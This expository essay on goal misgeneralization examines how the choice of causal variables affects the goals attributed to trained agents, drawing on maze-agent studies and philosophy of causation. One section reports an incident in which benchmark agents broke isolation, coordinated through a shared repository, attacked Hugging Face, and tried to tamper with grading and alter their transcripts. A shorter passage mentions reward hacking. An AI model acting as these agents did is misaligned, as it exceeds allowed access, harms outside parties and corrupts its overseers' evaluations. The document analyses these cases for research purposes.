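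4. Call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. A variable whose mechanism has a terminal arrow coming in is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism has one going out is a utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the right labels under certain assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the agent always responds optimally, that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way, and that an agent with several equally good decision rules always picks the same one. The last assumption counts against the idea that the mouse is indifferent between cheese and corner. Widening the corridors doesn't make either square more valuable, so an indifferent mouse that breaks ties consistently would have kept its 60/40 split.

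MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure requires someone to sort the variables by hand into mechanisms and ordinary variables, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. It also doesn't cover a mouse that adapts imperfectly, because the proof assumes optimal responses.

### How the labels depend on the variables

According to Kenton and colleagues, whether a variable is a decision, a utility or neither depends on which other variables are in the model. If the real utility is missing, the procedure labels its parents in the model (the variables with arrows into it) as utilities. If the real decision is missing, it labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions.

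Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, which determines how the thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. A modeler who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is its utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits correctness, the blueprint is still a decision, but its utility is the thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider each result reasonable given the variables included, because one can say that someone decided to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

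In one version of the maze example, the mouse keeps learning and its real utility is the score from its rule. The score depends on X, C and W, but the modeler has left W and the score out of the causal model. X is the only parent of the score that the mouse's decision affects, so the procedure should label X as a utility. As with the thermometer, the label is correct but incomplete. The mouse does care which square it reaches, but the modeler can't learn from the label which squares it prefers or that its preference depends on walls.

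The procedure would still deliver one useful result. If the experimenter changed only how U is computed, for instance by paying the mouse for some other square, this mouse wouldn't respond, because U is not what it maximizes. U would then fail to get the utility label. The modeler would learn that the mouse isn't pursuing the intended goal without having any idea what W is. (A mouse that never noticed the change in U would give the same result, so the experimenter has to make sure that it could.)

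### The goal of a policy that no longer learns

The mouse in the maze doesn't keep learning, though, and Kenton and colleagues generally don't count such a finished policy as an agent. They compare it to a thermostat. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, while designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Under their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its design process.

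This leaves the modeler with two ways to run the procedure on the mouse, and neither finds its goal:

- The modeler can treat training as part of the system, and retrain the mouse after each change. Retrained mice adapt to whatever pays, so D comes out as a decision and U as its utility. This is correct, but it only recovers the reward that the designers wrote.
- The modeler can test the finished policy alone. Its rule never changes, so there are no arrows into the mechanism of D. The procedure finds no decision, no utility and no agent.

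Goal misgeneralization is a claim about the finished policy's goal, so it needs a different basis for attributing goals. One such basis is how well a goal predicts behaviour, which Langosco and colleagues use in their definition. Kenton and colleagues criticize an earlier account of this kind because it considers only what a system actually does, and so may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

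A network can adapt after training ends if it has a memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to infer which environment they are in from their own experience. It proves that if such an agent's memory supports good enough predictions for a rich enough set of goals, one can decode from the memory how the environment responds to the agent's actions. An experimenter could test an agent like this directly by changing the ice, letting the agent slip a few times, and watching whether it compensates and which square it then reaches.

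The invented mouse has no memory, but it can see the maze. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, a finished policy without memory is an agent that returns the same policy for every intervention. That policy can still be optimal for many interventions if the agent can see everything relevant. The mouse sees where the cheese and the walls are, so its one policy is optimal for its score in every maze. If invisible ice sent it to the wrong square, it would keep making the same choice and do badly. With W added to the diagram, the mouse can therefore meet Friedl and colleagues' standard for robust capability on visible changes, although it doesn't count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

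### Signs of a missing variable

At least three explanations could account for the mouse missing the cheese in 400 mazes. The mouse may be following a variable that the model lacks, it may have lost competence, meaning it no longer does anything sensible in the new mazes, or it may really be choosing at random. Four observations help distinguish these explanations.

| Observation | Missing variable | Lost competence | Random choice between two goals |
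|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mouse ends up when it misses the cheese | Always the corner | Often scattered, or stuck on the way | Always the corner |
| Its route there | Direct | Often aimless | Direct |
| Ten reruns of the same maze | Same result every time | Depends on the policy | Results differ in almost every maze |
| Share of cheese in the wider mazes | Changes with the share of walls | May change if these mazes are harder | Stays near 60% |

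The place where failed runs end is easy to record but can mislead. The agent that Shah and colleagues confused by turning its view upside down also typically ended up near the top of the map. A broken policy that always pushes up and to the right might often reach the top right corner too. Adding walls helps, because the mouse then needs a detour to get there. If it takes the detour in maze after maze, that is good evidence that it can still navigate, but it doesn't show why the mouse went to the corner.

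Reruns are the best test for randomness. If the mouse tossed a 60/40 coin each time, ten reruns of each maze would all end the same way in about 6 of the 1,000 mazes, compared with all 1,000 if it follows its rule. However, reruns can't distinguish a damaged network from a healthy one if both always pick their highest-scoring move. A policy that adds randomness to its moves may also vary a little between reruns even though it follows a variable missing from the causal model.

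The drop from 600 to 100 shows that the four-variable model is wrong about something. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model is missing a variable or the mouse has become less competent, because a mouse that struggles in unfamiliar mazes might also reach the cheese less often. To tell which, the modeler has to combine the drop with the other observations, in this case that all 900 remaining runs ended in the corner.

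The definition by Shah and colleagues suggests a more direct test of competence. The modeler could briefly train the mouse on mazes with cheese in the open. If it learns to reach the cheese much faster than an untrained network would, it probably already had the ability. But there is no agreed threshold for how much faster is enough, and the extra training changes the goal the modeler wanted to study.

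None of these tests rules out a wrong belief. A mouse that wants cheese but has learned that yellow squares in the open are empty would take direct routes to the corner, repeat its choices exactly and go to the cheese less often when there are fewer walls. The same problem arises with the medical AI described by Bellot and colleagues, which chose a bad treatment because its causal model was wrong.

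Dong warns that studies can also give inconsistent results when the variable is fine but an intervention has side effects. For example, the software that moves the cheese might also redraw some of the walls. The modeler can check this by moving the cheese away and back. If the mouse then behaves differently, the software has changed something else, and the modeler should repair the software before looking for new variables.

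The strongest evidence for a missing variable is a candidate variable that accounts for every run, as W does. But some rule will always fit runs that are already finished, even if that rule is only a list of the 600 mazes in which the mouse went to the cheese. A modeler who suspects walls should therefore write down a prediction for each new maze before running the mouse in it. The list makes no prediction for a new maze, while W predicts in which 100 of the 1,000 wider mazes the mouse will go to the cheese, and that it will go to the corner in the other 900.

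## How a learned goal can fall outside the chosen variables

The invented mouse's goal depended on walls, which the modeler had left out. A goal can also be missing from a causal model for other reasons, which need different fixes. Each mouse in the table goes to the corner in every training maze, because the cheese is there.

| What the mouse heads for | What the four-variable model lacks | Can C, D, X and U express the goal? |
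|---|---|---|
| The cheese if its square touches a wall, otherwise the corner | The walls | No |
| The cheese if it lies in the left half of its square, otherwise the corner | Detail inside C, which records only the square | No |
| The cheese if it is in the top half of the maze, otherwise the corner | Nothing | Yes |
| The brightest patch in the picture | The picture | No |
| Whatever makes the testing software log a success | The log | Only while the log agrees with U |
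| Sometimes the cheese and sometimes the corner, with no ranking that holds across mazes | Whatever sets the context, if anything does | Only by a utility that copies the behaviour |

An agent may also have learned a habit instead of a goal. A habit is a response tied to a cue, such as "turn left at every junction", that continues even after it stops being useful. The evidence for a goal is stronger if the agent reaches the same outcome by new routes, goes out of its way for it, or makes choices that one could have predicted from its other choices. An agent that only repeats the same behavior in familiar circumstances could have either a habit or a goal.

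### A feature left out altogether

A goal depends on an omitted feature if the agent's behaviour changes when something in the environment changes but every variable in the model keeps its value. For the mouse, the test is to rebuild the walls and leave the cheese where it is.

The best evidence comes from agents trained in more than one stage. Brown and Young trained 96 of their maze agents twice, for 3 million steps each time. An agent might first learn to reach a blue ring and then a red cross, with nothing else in the maze to reach. Brown and Young then tested which of two objects each agent preferred, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object had none of them. In the ring and cross example, a causal model built from the second training environment would have no variable for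 "blue" or "ring", since nothing blue or ring-shaped appeared there.

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. A model that used only the last training stage predicted worse than their full model, but one that used both stages and ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so the content of the training mattered more than its order. The agents chose between objects in new mazes, and their choices mostly fitted a single ranking, which is fairly good evidence, for a toy setting, that they had learned goals. However, Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one kind of network.

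In that study, the training records list the missing feature. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a stranger case. Agents were trained to reach a yellow line and then tested with two invisible objects, black on a black background. An agent that moves at random takes 96 steps on average to reach an object, but some of the trained agents took only 38. Neither colour nor shape could have guided them, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek leave open what did. A habit of sweeping through the maze in a set way would explain the result.

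Experimenters test features they have thought of, so controlled studies mostly find features that someone built in. The tidier published examples are therefore not evidence that goals like the mouse's are rare.

### Something finer than a modelled variable

Sometimes the model has roughly the right variable, but the variable lumps together values that the agent treats differently. To test for this, the modeler keeps the variable's value fixed and brings it about in another way, much as the same total cholesterol can come from different amounts of LDL and HDL. For example, the modeler can move the cheese from the left half of its square to the right half, which changes its position in a way that C doesn't record. Changing only the walls around the cheese wouldn't test this, because the cheese's position would stay the same.

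In the most thoroughly studied example, Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. They had placed the yellow line at random in training, so the agent could not rely on its position. The figure comes from 102 runs and excludes those where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They interpreted the result as the agent having generalized by colour. A modeler would naturally describe each object by two yes-or-no variables, "yellow" and "line".

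Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this result weaker than it looks. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so the agent often couldn't see the red line it was supposedly rejecting. The yellow line and the yellow gem also had slightly different shades.

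They therefore built a simpler version, a 5 × 5 maze without dead ends and with objects in pure colours. This cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, and they trained over 1,000 agents. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object. They counted a choice rate of 80% as a full preference, because agents sometimes step on one object on the way to another (about 20% of the time, in a test with an invisible object).

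The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. The model with the variables "yellow" and "line" can't explain this change, because red and green lines have the same values on both.

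Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives the picture, which is as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. If the background is black, one can work out what an agent that relied on only one grid would see.

| Choice offered | Agent that uses only the red grid | Agent that uses only the green grid |
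|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both, and the line looks just like the one in training | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both, and the line looks just like the one in training |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

So the same agent can seem to care about colour in one test and about shape in another. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both grids. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the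 yellow gem. An agent that used only the green grid wouldn't do this, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect it had learned both colour and shape.

Another experiment does not fit the explanation well. They trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red grid carries any signal. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they gave the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. They say they can't explain this.

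These agents take short routes in mazes they have never seen, which is good evidence that they competently pursue something. What they pursue varies with the seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So a modeler who finds the right variables for one trained agent may need different ones after retraining with the same procedure.

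Whether a goal like "whatever is bright in the green grid" is definable depends on how the modeler represents colour. If the variable's values are the eight pure colours, the goal is a function of it, because green, yellow, cyan and white have full green and the other four have none. If the variable only records whether the object is yellow, the goal is undefinable. With ordinary colours, a variable with values such as "yellow" and "red" would also be too coarse, because different shades of yellow contain different amounts of green.

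A similar puzzle exists for image classifiers. Langosco and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019) on whether adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, are "bugs or features". The classifier may have malfunctioned, or it may be relying on features that predict the label but that people don't perceive. Langosco and colleagues think it is hard to separate a lost capability from a wrong goal in such classifiers, and easier in agents, where knowing how the environment works is distinct from knowing what is rewarded. The work on colour grids gives a small example of an agent relying on something that people can't see separately, since people looking at a yellow line don't see its red and green parts.

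### A combination of modelled variables

A goal can require several variables at once, as with "yellow and a line" or "keys, as long as there are chests left to open", and still be definable without a new variable. A modeler may miss such a goal by testing the existing variables only one at a time, and can avoid this by varying them both separately and together. If making an object yellow adds the same amount to its attraction whether or not it is a line, the effects of the two features add up, but if yellowness counts only for lines, the goal is a conjunction.

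Langosco's test, a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, can't distinguish an agent that cares only about colour from one that cares about both colour and shape, but more about colour. Telling them apart also requires a choice between a red line and a red gem.

Brown and Young's 276 pairs contain many comparisons of this kind. Their model gives each object a value that is a weighted sum of its features, so a red cross gets the value of "red" plus the value of "cross". They compared this with a version that also had a term for every pair of features, which could represent "red and a cross" as worth more than its parts. The simple sum predicted better in all four evaluations, which is mild evidence against conjunctions in such mazes. However, the models also differed in another way, because only the simple sum had terms for how training on one feature changes the value of another. Brown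 and Young also warn that sums suit a world in which every object is a colour plus a shape, and may fail where goals have a more complex structure.

A learned goal can also combine position and appearance. Langosco and colleagues varied the training of their cheese-seeking mouse by placing the cheese at random within a region at the upper right, with region sizes from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, by which point going to the upper right no longer perfectly predicted reward. The policy plausibly used both where the cheese usually was and what it looked like, and a modeler can write any such rule with C and X.

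Writing the rule down can still be hard when every variable is available. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys, uses up one for each chest it opens, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The researchers describe the goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. When the agents visit chests presumably depends on the numbers of keys and chests, but the description doesn't specify how.

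Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the same difficulty with this game and call the proxy goal hard to define. They instead measured the average number of keys the agent was carrying. Their distinguishing mazes had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably overvaluing them. They also checked that low reward came mainly from pursuing keys and not from incompetence.

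The agent's detours across the maze for distant keys suggest that it learned more than a habit of grabbing any key that comes close. It could have learned such a habit because keys were scarce in training, so picking one up was nearly always right. The habit could produce some of the same behaviour, but it wouldn't explain the detours.

### A property of the picture

Keys and Chests also produced a stranger failure. The top right corner of the screen shows pictures of the keys that the agent already holds. Occasionally, an agent in the test mazes got distracted by these pictures and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, although the game gave it no way to do so. The modeler's variables would include the keys in the maze and the keys in hand, but not the pictures that the agent was pursuing.

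A goal is a property of the observation if its value can change when only the picture changes and the maze stays the same. Giving the agent a false picture shows very little about whether its goal is of this kind, because a policy without memory has only the picture to act on and will follow a false one whatever its goal is. For example, a mouse whose goal is the cheese in the maze would also go to cheese that appears only in the picture.

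A better test offers the agent a choice between the two. The modeler could put real cheese on one square and, on another, a switch that paints cheese into the picture. The mouse also needs enough experience to tell them apart, because otherwise a preference for the switch may just be a mistake. By this standard, the evidence from the displayed keys is only suggestive, because an agent stuck in a corner would look much the same as one pursuing anything key-shaped.

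In a simulated maze, an object's colour exists only in the picture, so the colour-grid results could also belong here. The distinction between an object and the agent's observation of it matters most once the agent can change the observation without changing the object.

Goals of this kind can't be defined in a model that contains only the maze, even if the model describes every wall and object. They become definable if the modeler adds the picture as a variable. In the study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the picture consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so adding it creates the same difficulty as using a full-state model.

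### A property of the scoring

An agent's goal may also concern the procedure that judges its success. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to break into a target program through a specified vulnerability and return a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified vulnerability couldn't be used to get the flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

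On a solvable task, an agent that wants to do the task properly, one that wants the flag and one that wants a passing score would all do the same thing, so their behavior there could not show which aim they had. The impossible tasks separated these aims by accident, much as moving the cheese out of the corner separates the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. They had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag the motives the agents expressed, allowing several per agent.

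| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts of 97 and 89 hardly separate the two main explanations. When asked for each agent's primary motive, the AI systems chose the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators say they didn't have time to inspect this analysis carefully, and that the two motives were often ambiguous because an agent might want records of past runs for reasons other than copying a solution. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning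 and collaboration*, also names learning how the scorer works as the most common reason for joining, but he was one of the investigators, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence than the tags. Within hours, they worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the flag for any task. Agents that wanted only the answer could have submitted it and stopped. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they continued, trying to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their transcripts and tamper with the grading, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution.

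According to METR, OpenAI had never implemented the check on transcripts. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Much of the agents' activity over those days therefore depended on a variable that existed only in their beliefs, and an accurate causal model of the evaluation would omit it. The goal "get a passing score" can still be defined in a model that separates "task done as intended" from "score awarded". But to predict how an agent will pursue that score, the modeler also needs to include the agent's beliefs about the scorer, including the nonexistent check. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent and the modeler share the same variables.

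These transcripts are strong evidence of goal-directed behaviour, in the sense that the agents weighed means against ends. One agent had set up code that would report back when the scorer ran. It reasoned that the evidence for its flag was already more than 90% strong, while the code had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its own submission. It deleted the code minutes before submitting. It is less clear that all the agents had the same goal. Some ended their own runs early or put their own target program at risk so that others could learn something. A goal of passing their own test doesn't explain this.

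One can test whether a goal concerns the scoring by changing how a task is scored, telling the agent about the change and keeping the task itself the same. If agents were told that nobody would read the transcripts, one that wanted a passing score should submit its flag at once, while one that wanted to do the task properly should not. METR's team couldn't run this test on the model most involved because they couldn't query it. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. If training had rewarded passing scores however agents obtained them, the fault would lie in the reward, and the incident wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization.

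### Tendencies without a single target

The remaining possibility is that the agent doesn't have a single goal, meaning that no one ranking of outcomes fits its choices across contexts. Researchers can test this by estimating a ranking from some of the agent's choices and checking whether it predicts the rest.

The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their objects passed this test for about 90% of held-out pairs. With s for an object's score, they assume that an agent reaches A before B with probability

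P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that the agent will choose A over B with probability 0.73. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, the model predicts the same probability for choosing B over C, and it must predict 0.88 for choosing A over C. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In this part of the study, training never offered the agents a choice of two objects, so it gave them no reason to rank objects consistently. They mostly did so anyway, which suggests that they had something like a single goal, at least in these mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed one circular preference among their 512 agents. That agent favoured cyan over yellow, yellow over purple and purple over cyan, but the margins were so small that they put it down to chance.

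Other agents' goals are harder to summarize. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, used a simple environment where they could explicitly specify only some of the goals to the agent. They found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice of goal was often inexplicable. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, as an instruction would, and they call this implicit goal conditioning.

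If this explanation is right, the agents of Dorn and colleagues resemble the invented mouse, and finding the feature that controls the switch would remove the apparent mixture of goals, as adding W did for the mouse. If no such feature exists, the mixture is real. Their results show that the agents pursue several goals rather than just following a habit, but the word "inexplicable" leaves open whether such a feature exists. Rerunning the agents would at least distinguish a hidden switch from a random choice.

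In language models, the context can be a written instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies what happens when developers train a model to behave in a certain way under one fixed system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user writes anything. Across four behaviours and two models, the behaviour spread less to other contexts the farther the training prompt was from the model's default persona, the character it normally adopts. Training under the default persona made later spread broader, and training that preserved the model's default behaviour kept the new behaviour from spreading. Adding a training term based on this finding reduced reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned) without a loss of accuracy.

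To predict such a model's behaviour, a modeler would need a variable for how far the current context is from the default persona, but no description of the task contains one. The experiments used fixed system prompts, which are easy to record. The paper points out that a context may also build up over several turns, or come from a document or the way a user frames a request. It adds that researchers can't measure the spread as cleanly in those cases until they define what counts as the same context. The study measures how far trained behaviours spread and doesn't test whether a model pursues anything by new means, so it is better evidence for tendencies tied to context than for a learned goal.

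Being able to define a utility is not very informative in these cases. Once the modeler adds the context to the model, they can define a utility that rewards the agent for whatever responses it gives. This is possible for any fixed policy, and such a utility can't be used to predict how the agent will respond in a context the modeler hasn't yet observed.

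## Which variables a causal model should contain, and when two sets can be translated

Adding W made the mouse's goal definable and removed the apparent randomness. To add a missing variable in other cases, the modeler must know which one to add and be able to state it, measure it, set it, and vary it separately from the others. These requirements look easy to meet for the invented mouse because the reader learned its rule before looking for the variable.

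### What "add the missing variable" assumes

W can be stated in one sentence because people already have a word for walls. Some agents respond to things that nobody has put into words. Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't tell what the maze agents were using to find invisible objects. One can always write a formula over the image's pixels instead, but it is hard to think of a new situation that would test such a formula.

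The modeler must also be able to measure the variable and set it. Dong calls an intervention well-defined for a particular study if the effect of interest has a determinate size under ideal interventions, and if researchers can work out that size from the interventions they have. An ideal intervention overrides whatever normally determines the variable, affects the outcome only through that variable, and has no connection to the outcome's other causes. It only has to be conceivable. Nobody can double the distance between the moon and the earth, but Newton's mechanics still determines what would happen to the tides. W is much easier to set, since software can rebuild the walls. An agent's beliefs are harder to set. In the Hugging Face incident, researchers could have told the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, but they couldn't have made sure the agents believed it.

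Kenton and colleagues recommend that variables be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. W does not meet this condition. In a maze of 5 × 5 squares, the cheese has 25 possible places and W has two values, which gives 50 combinations. Only 34 can occur, because the 16 squares along the edge always touch the outer wall and so allow only one value of W. If the model also contains the wall layout, the cheese's place and the layout together fix W's value, so nobody can change W while holding both constant. The standard definition of an ideal intervention assumes that the variables have no such links, and Dong notes that the definition needs revising when they do.

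The modeler can omit the layout and place the cheese only on the nine inner squares, where all 18 combinations of C and W are possible. Or they can keep the layout and treat W as shorthand for a function of the layout and C, but they still have to find that function.

Finding the mouse's rule takes few tests once the modeler knows which variables it depends on. Suppose the modeler has guessed that the mouse's choice depends only on which sides of the cheese's square have walls. The mouse can reach the cheese only if at least one side is open, so there are 15 possible patterns of walls. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rules of the form "go to the cheese for these patterns and to the corner for the rest", and all of them produce the same behaviour in training, where the cheese is in the corner. Fifteen test mazes, one for each pattern, would settle which rule the mouse follows.

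The training data don't help with that. Casini and colleagues propose detecting ill-defined variables by representing the data as a mixture of independent components, but this method requires the relevant features to vary, and W never varied in training.

### Advice on choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds decisions and utilities among variables that someone has already chosen, and they say it doesn't explain how to choose them. They advise that the variables be logically independent and that there be a clear way to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. They also ask that each variable represent something an agent can use as a means or something valuable in itself, and that its values cover every possibility without overlapping.

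This advice is sensible for describing a task. But walls are neither a means nor an end in a maze where the mouse can reach any square, and W matters only because this policy responds to it. A modeler who followed the advice before seeing the mouse misbehave would therefore have left W out.

More detail can make a model worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" advises it by predicting the reward for each one. In one plausible causal influence diagram, only the critic is an agent and the actor's choice is an ordinary variable. Analyzing that diagram leads to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward. A coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent gives the right answer. The correct detailed diagram marks both as agents, but the analysis works only for diagrams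 with a single agent and would first have to be extended to several.

The philosopher James Woodward has gone further in working out what makes a variable good for causal analysis. His theory, interventionism, defines causes by what would happen under interventions. Among other things, he favours variables that people can measure and manipulate, that they can set independently of one another, that have relationships which hold in a wide range of circumstances, and that need only a few arrows between them. He ties these criteria to the aim of the inquiry, but he doesn't think this makes the choice subjective. Once researchers have settled on an aim, such as causal explanation or accurate prediction, the system itself determines which variables serve that aim.

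W does well by these standards. The rule "the cheese if W = 1, otherwise the corner" held in both sets of test mazes, while the 60/40 split held in only one. However, the modeler can apply these standards only to candidates they already have.

Franklin-Hall (2014) objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that interventionism puts too few constraints on variables. Anything with at least two possible values qualifies, however artificial. Suppose a car takes a bend at 50 mph and crashes. One explanation cites a variable with the values "50 mph" and "20 mph", and another cites a variable with the values "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". The second, broader explanation seems better, and Woodward has tried to explain why by requiring causes to be proportional to their effects, or "just enough" for them.

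Franklin-Hall tests this requirement by looking for strange variables that satisfy it. As Woodward states it, the requirement can't choose between levels of description. If one adds that the values of a variable must exhaust the possible causes, the requirement favors explanations that are too broad. If a pigeon pecks at red things but would also have pecked if tickled or offered food, the winning explanation of its peck is that it was "shown something red, or tickled, or offered food", which no scientist would give. Franklin-Hall thinks that trading this requirement off against stability doesn't solve the problem either, and that every causal theory of explanation faces some version of it.

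The mouse's rule looks similar to the pigeon's explanation. "The cheese if it touches a wall, otherwise the corner" is the kind of variable one would like to exclude from a scientific explanation, but a model without it would describe this mouse incorrectly. If the aim is to predict what a trained network will do, the variable's accuracy in new mazes matters more than how natural it seems.

Others think it is fine for causal claims to depend on the chosen variables. Woodward originally defined a cause relative to a set of variables, but later removed this relativity from his most general notion of cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original approach because causal concepts are meant to help people reason about manipulating things. This is reasonable for someone who controls the manipulations, but in deployment many changes occur regardless of which variables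 the modeler chose.

### Green, grue and the mouse's favourite square

Even a complete description of a system doesn't determine which variables to use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about emeralds not yet examined. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mixes colour and date, since a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) could define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

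We can define a variable like grue in the maze. Let Q be the cheese's square if that square touches a wall, and the corner otherwise. C and Q together carry the same information as C and W, because W = 1 when Q and C are the same square and W = 0 when they differ. (This works because the corner always touches a wall.) In terms of C and Q, the mouse's behaviour is simple, since it always goes to Q, so a penalty on complicated goals would no longer count against this goal.

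Spirtes shows how such a translation affects a causal model. Suppose two particles have unrelated positions P₁ and P₂, and let C′ = 2P₁ + P₂ and D′ = P₁ + 2P₂. Together, C′ and D′ determine both positions. If P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, then C′ = 7 and D′ = 8.

| Action | P₁ and P₂ afterwards | C′ and D′ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Set P₁ to 0 and leave P₂ alone | 0 and 3 | 3 and 6 |
| Set C′ to 4 and leave D′ alone | 0 and 4 | 4 and 8 |

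An intervention on one variable in either language changes both variables in the other. If the positions vary independently and to the same degree, C′ and D′ have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that this can't happen. In another of Spirtes's examples, translation turns a single arrow from A to B into a loop in which the new variables affect each other.

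In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random term. He takes this to suggest that no set of causal variables is the "correct" one, and then considers whether the possibility of intervening or a preference for simpler systems could favour one set over another.

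Being able to intervene does help with the particles. They are in different places, so changing C′ while keeping D′ fixed would require moving both at once in a coordinated way. It also helps in the maze. When the cheese is on an inner square, all 18 combinations of C and W can occur. C and Q have 90 combinations, since Q could be any of ten squares for each of the cheese's nine places, but only 18 of them can occur. Moving the cheese from one walled square to another changes only C in the language of C and W, but changes both variables in the language of C and Q.

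Spirtes doubts that this works in general. Psychological, biological and economic variables don't occupy separate regions of space, and the actions people take, such as passing a law or giving a drug, may well change a mixture of them. A drug could change total cholesterol without changing the difference between its two kinds. The units inside a trained network are more like these variables than like the particles, because one unit need not correspond to one feature.

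### When a simple causal model is a correct summary

Two sets of variables can also differ in detail, so that one model summarizes the other. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* states when such a summary is correct. A function τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, for instance by dropping a variable or taking an average. Another function, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. The simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

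P(τ(detailed state) after i) = P(simple state after ω(i)).

Intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model.

Every intervention on the simple model must also correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that somebody could in principle carry it out. The function ω must also preserve order, which means that if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their translations. Suppose two quantities always cancel, and the simple model contains only their sum. Without any intervention the sum is 0, but setting one of the quantities to 0 makes the sum vary. If ω didn't have to preserve order, it could translate no intervention on the detailed model into setting the sum to 0 in the simple one, and the probabilities would still agree.

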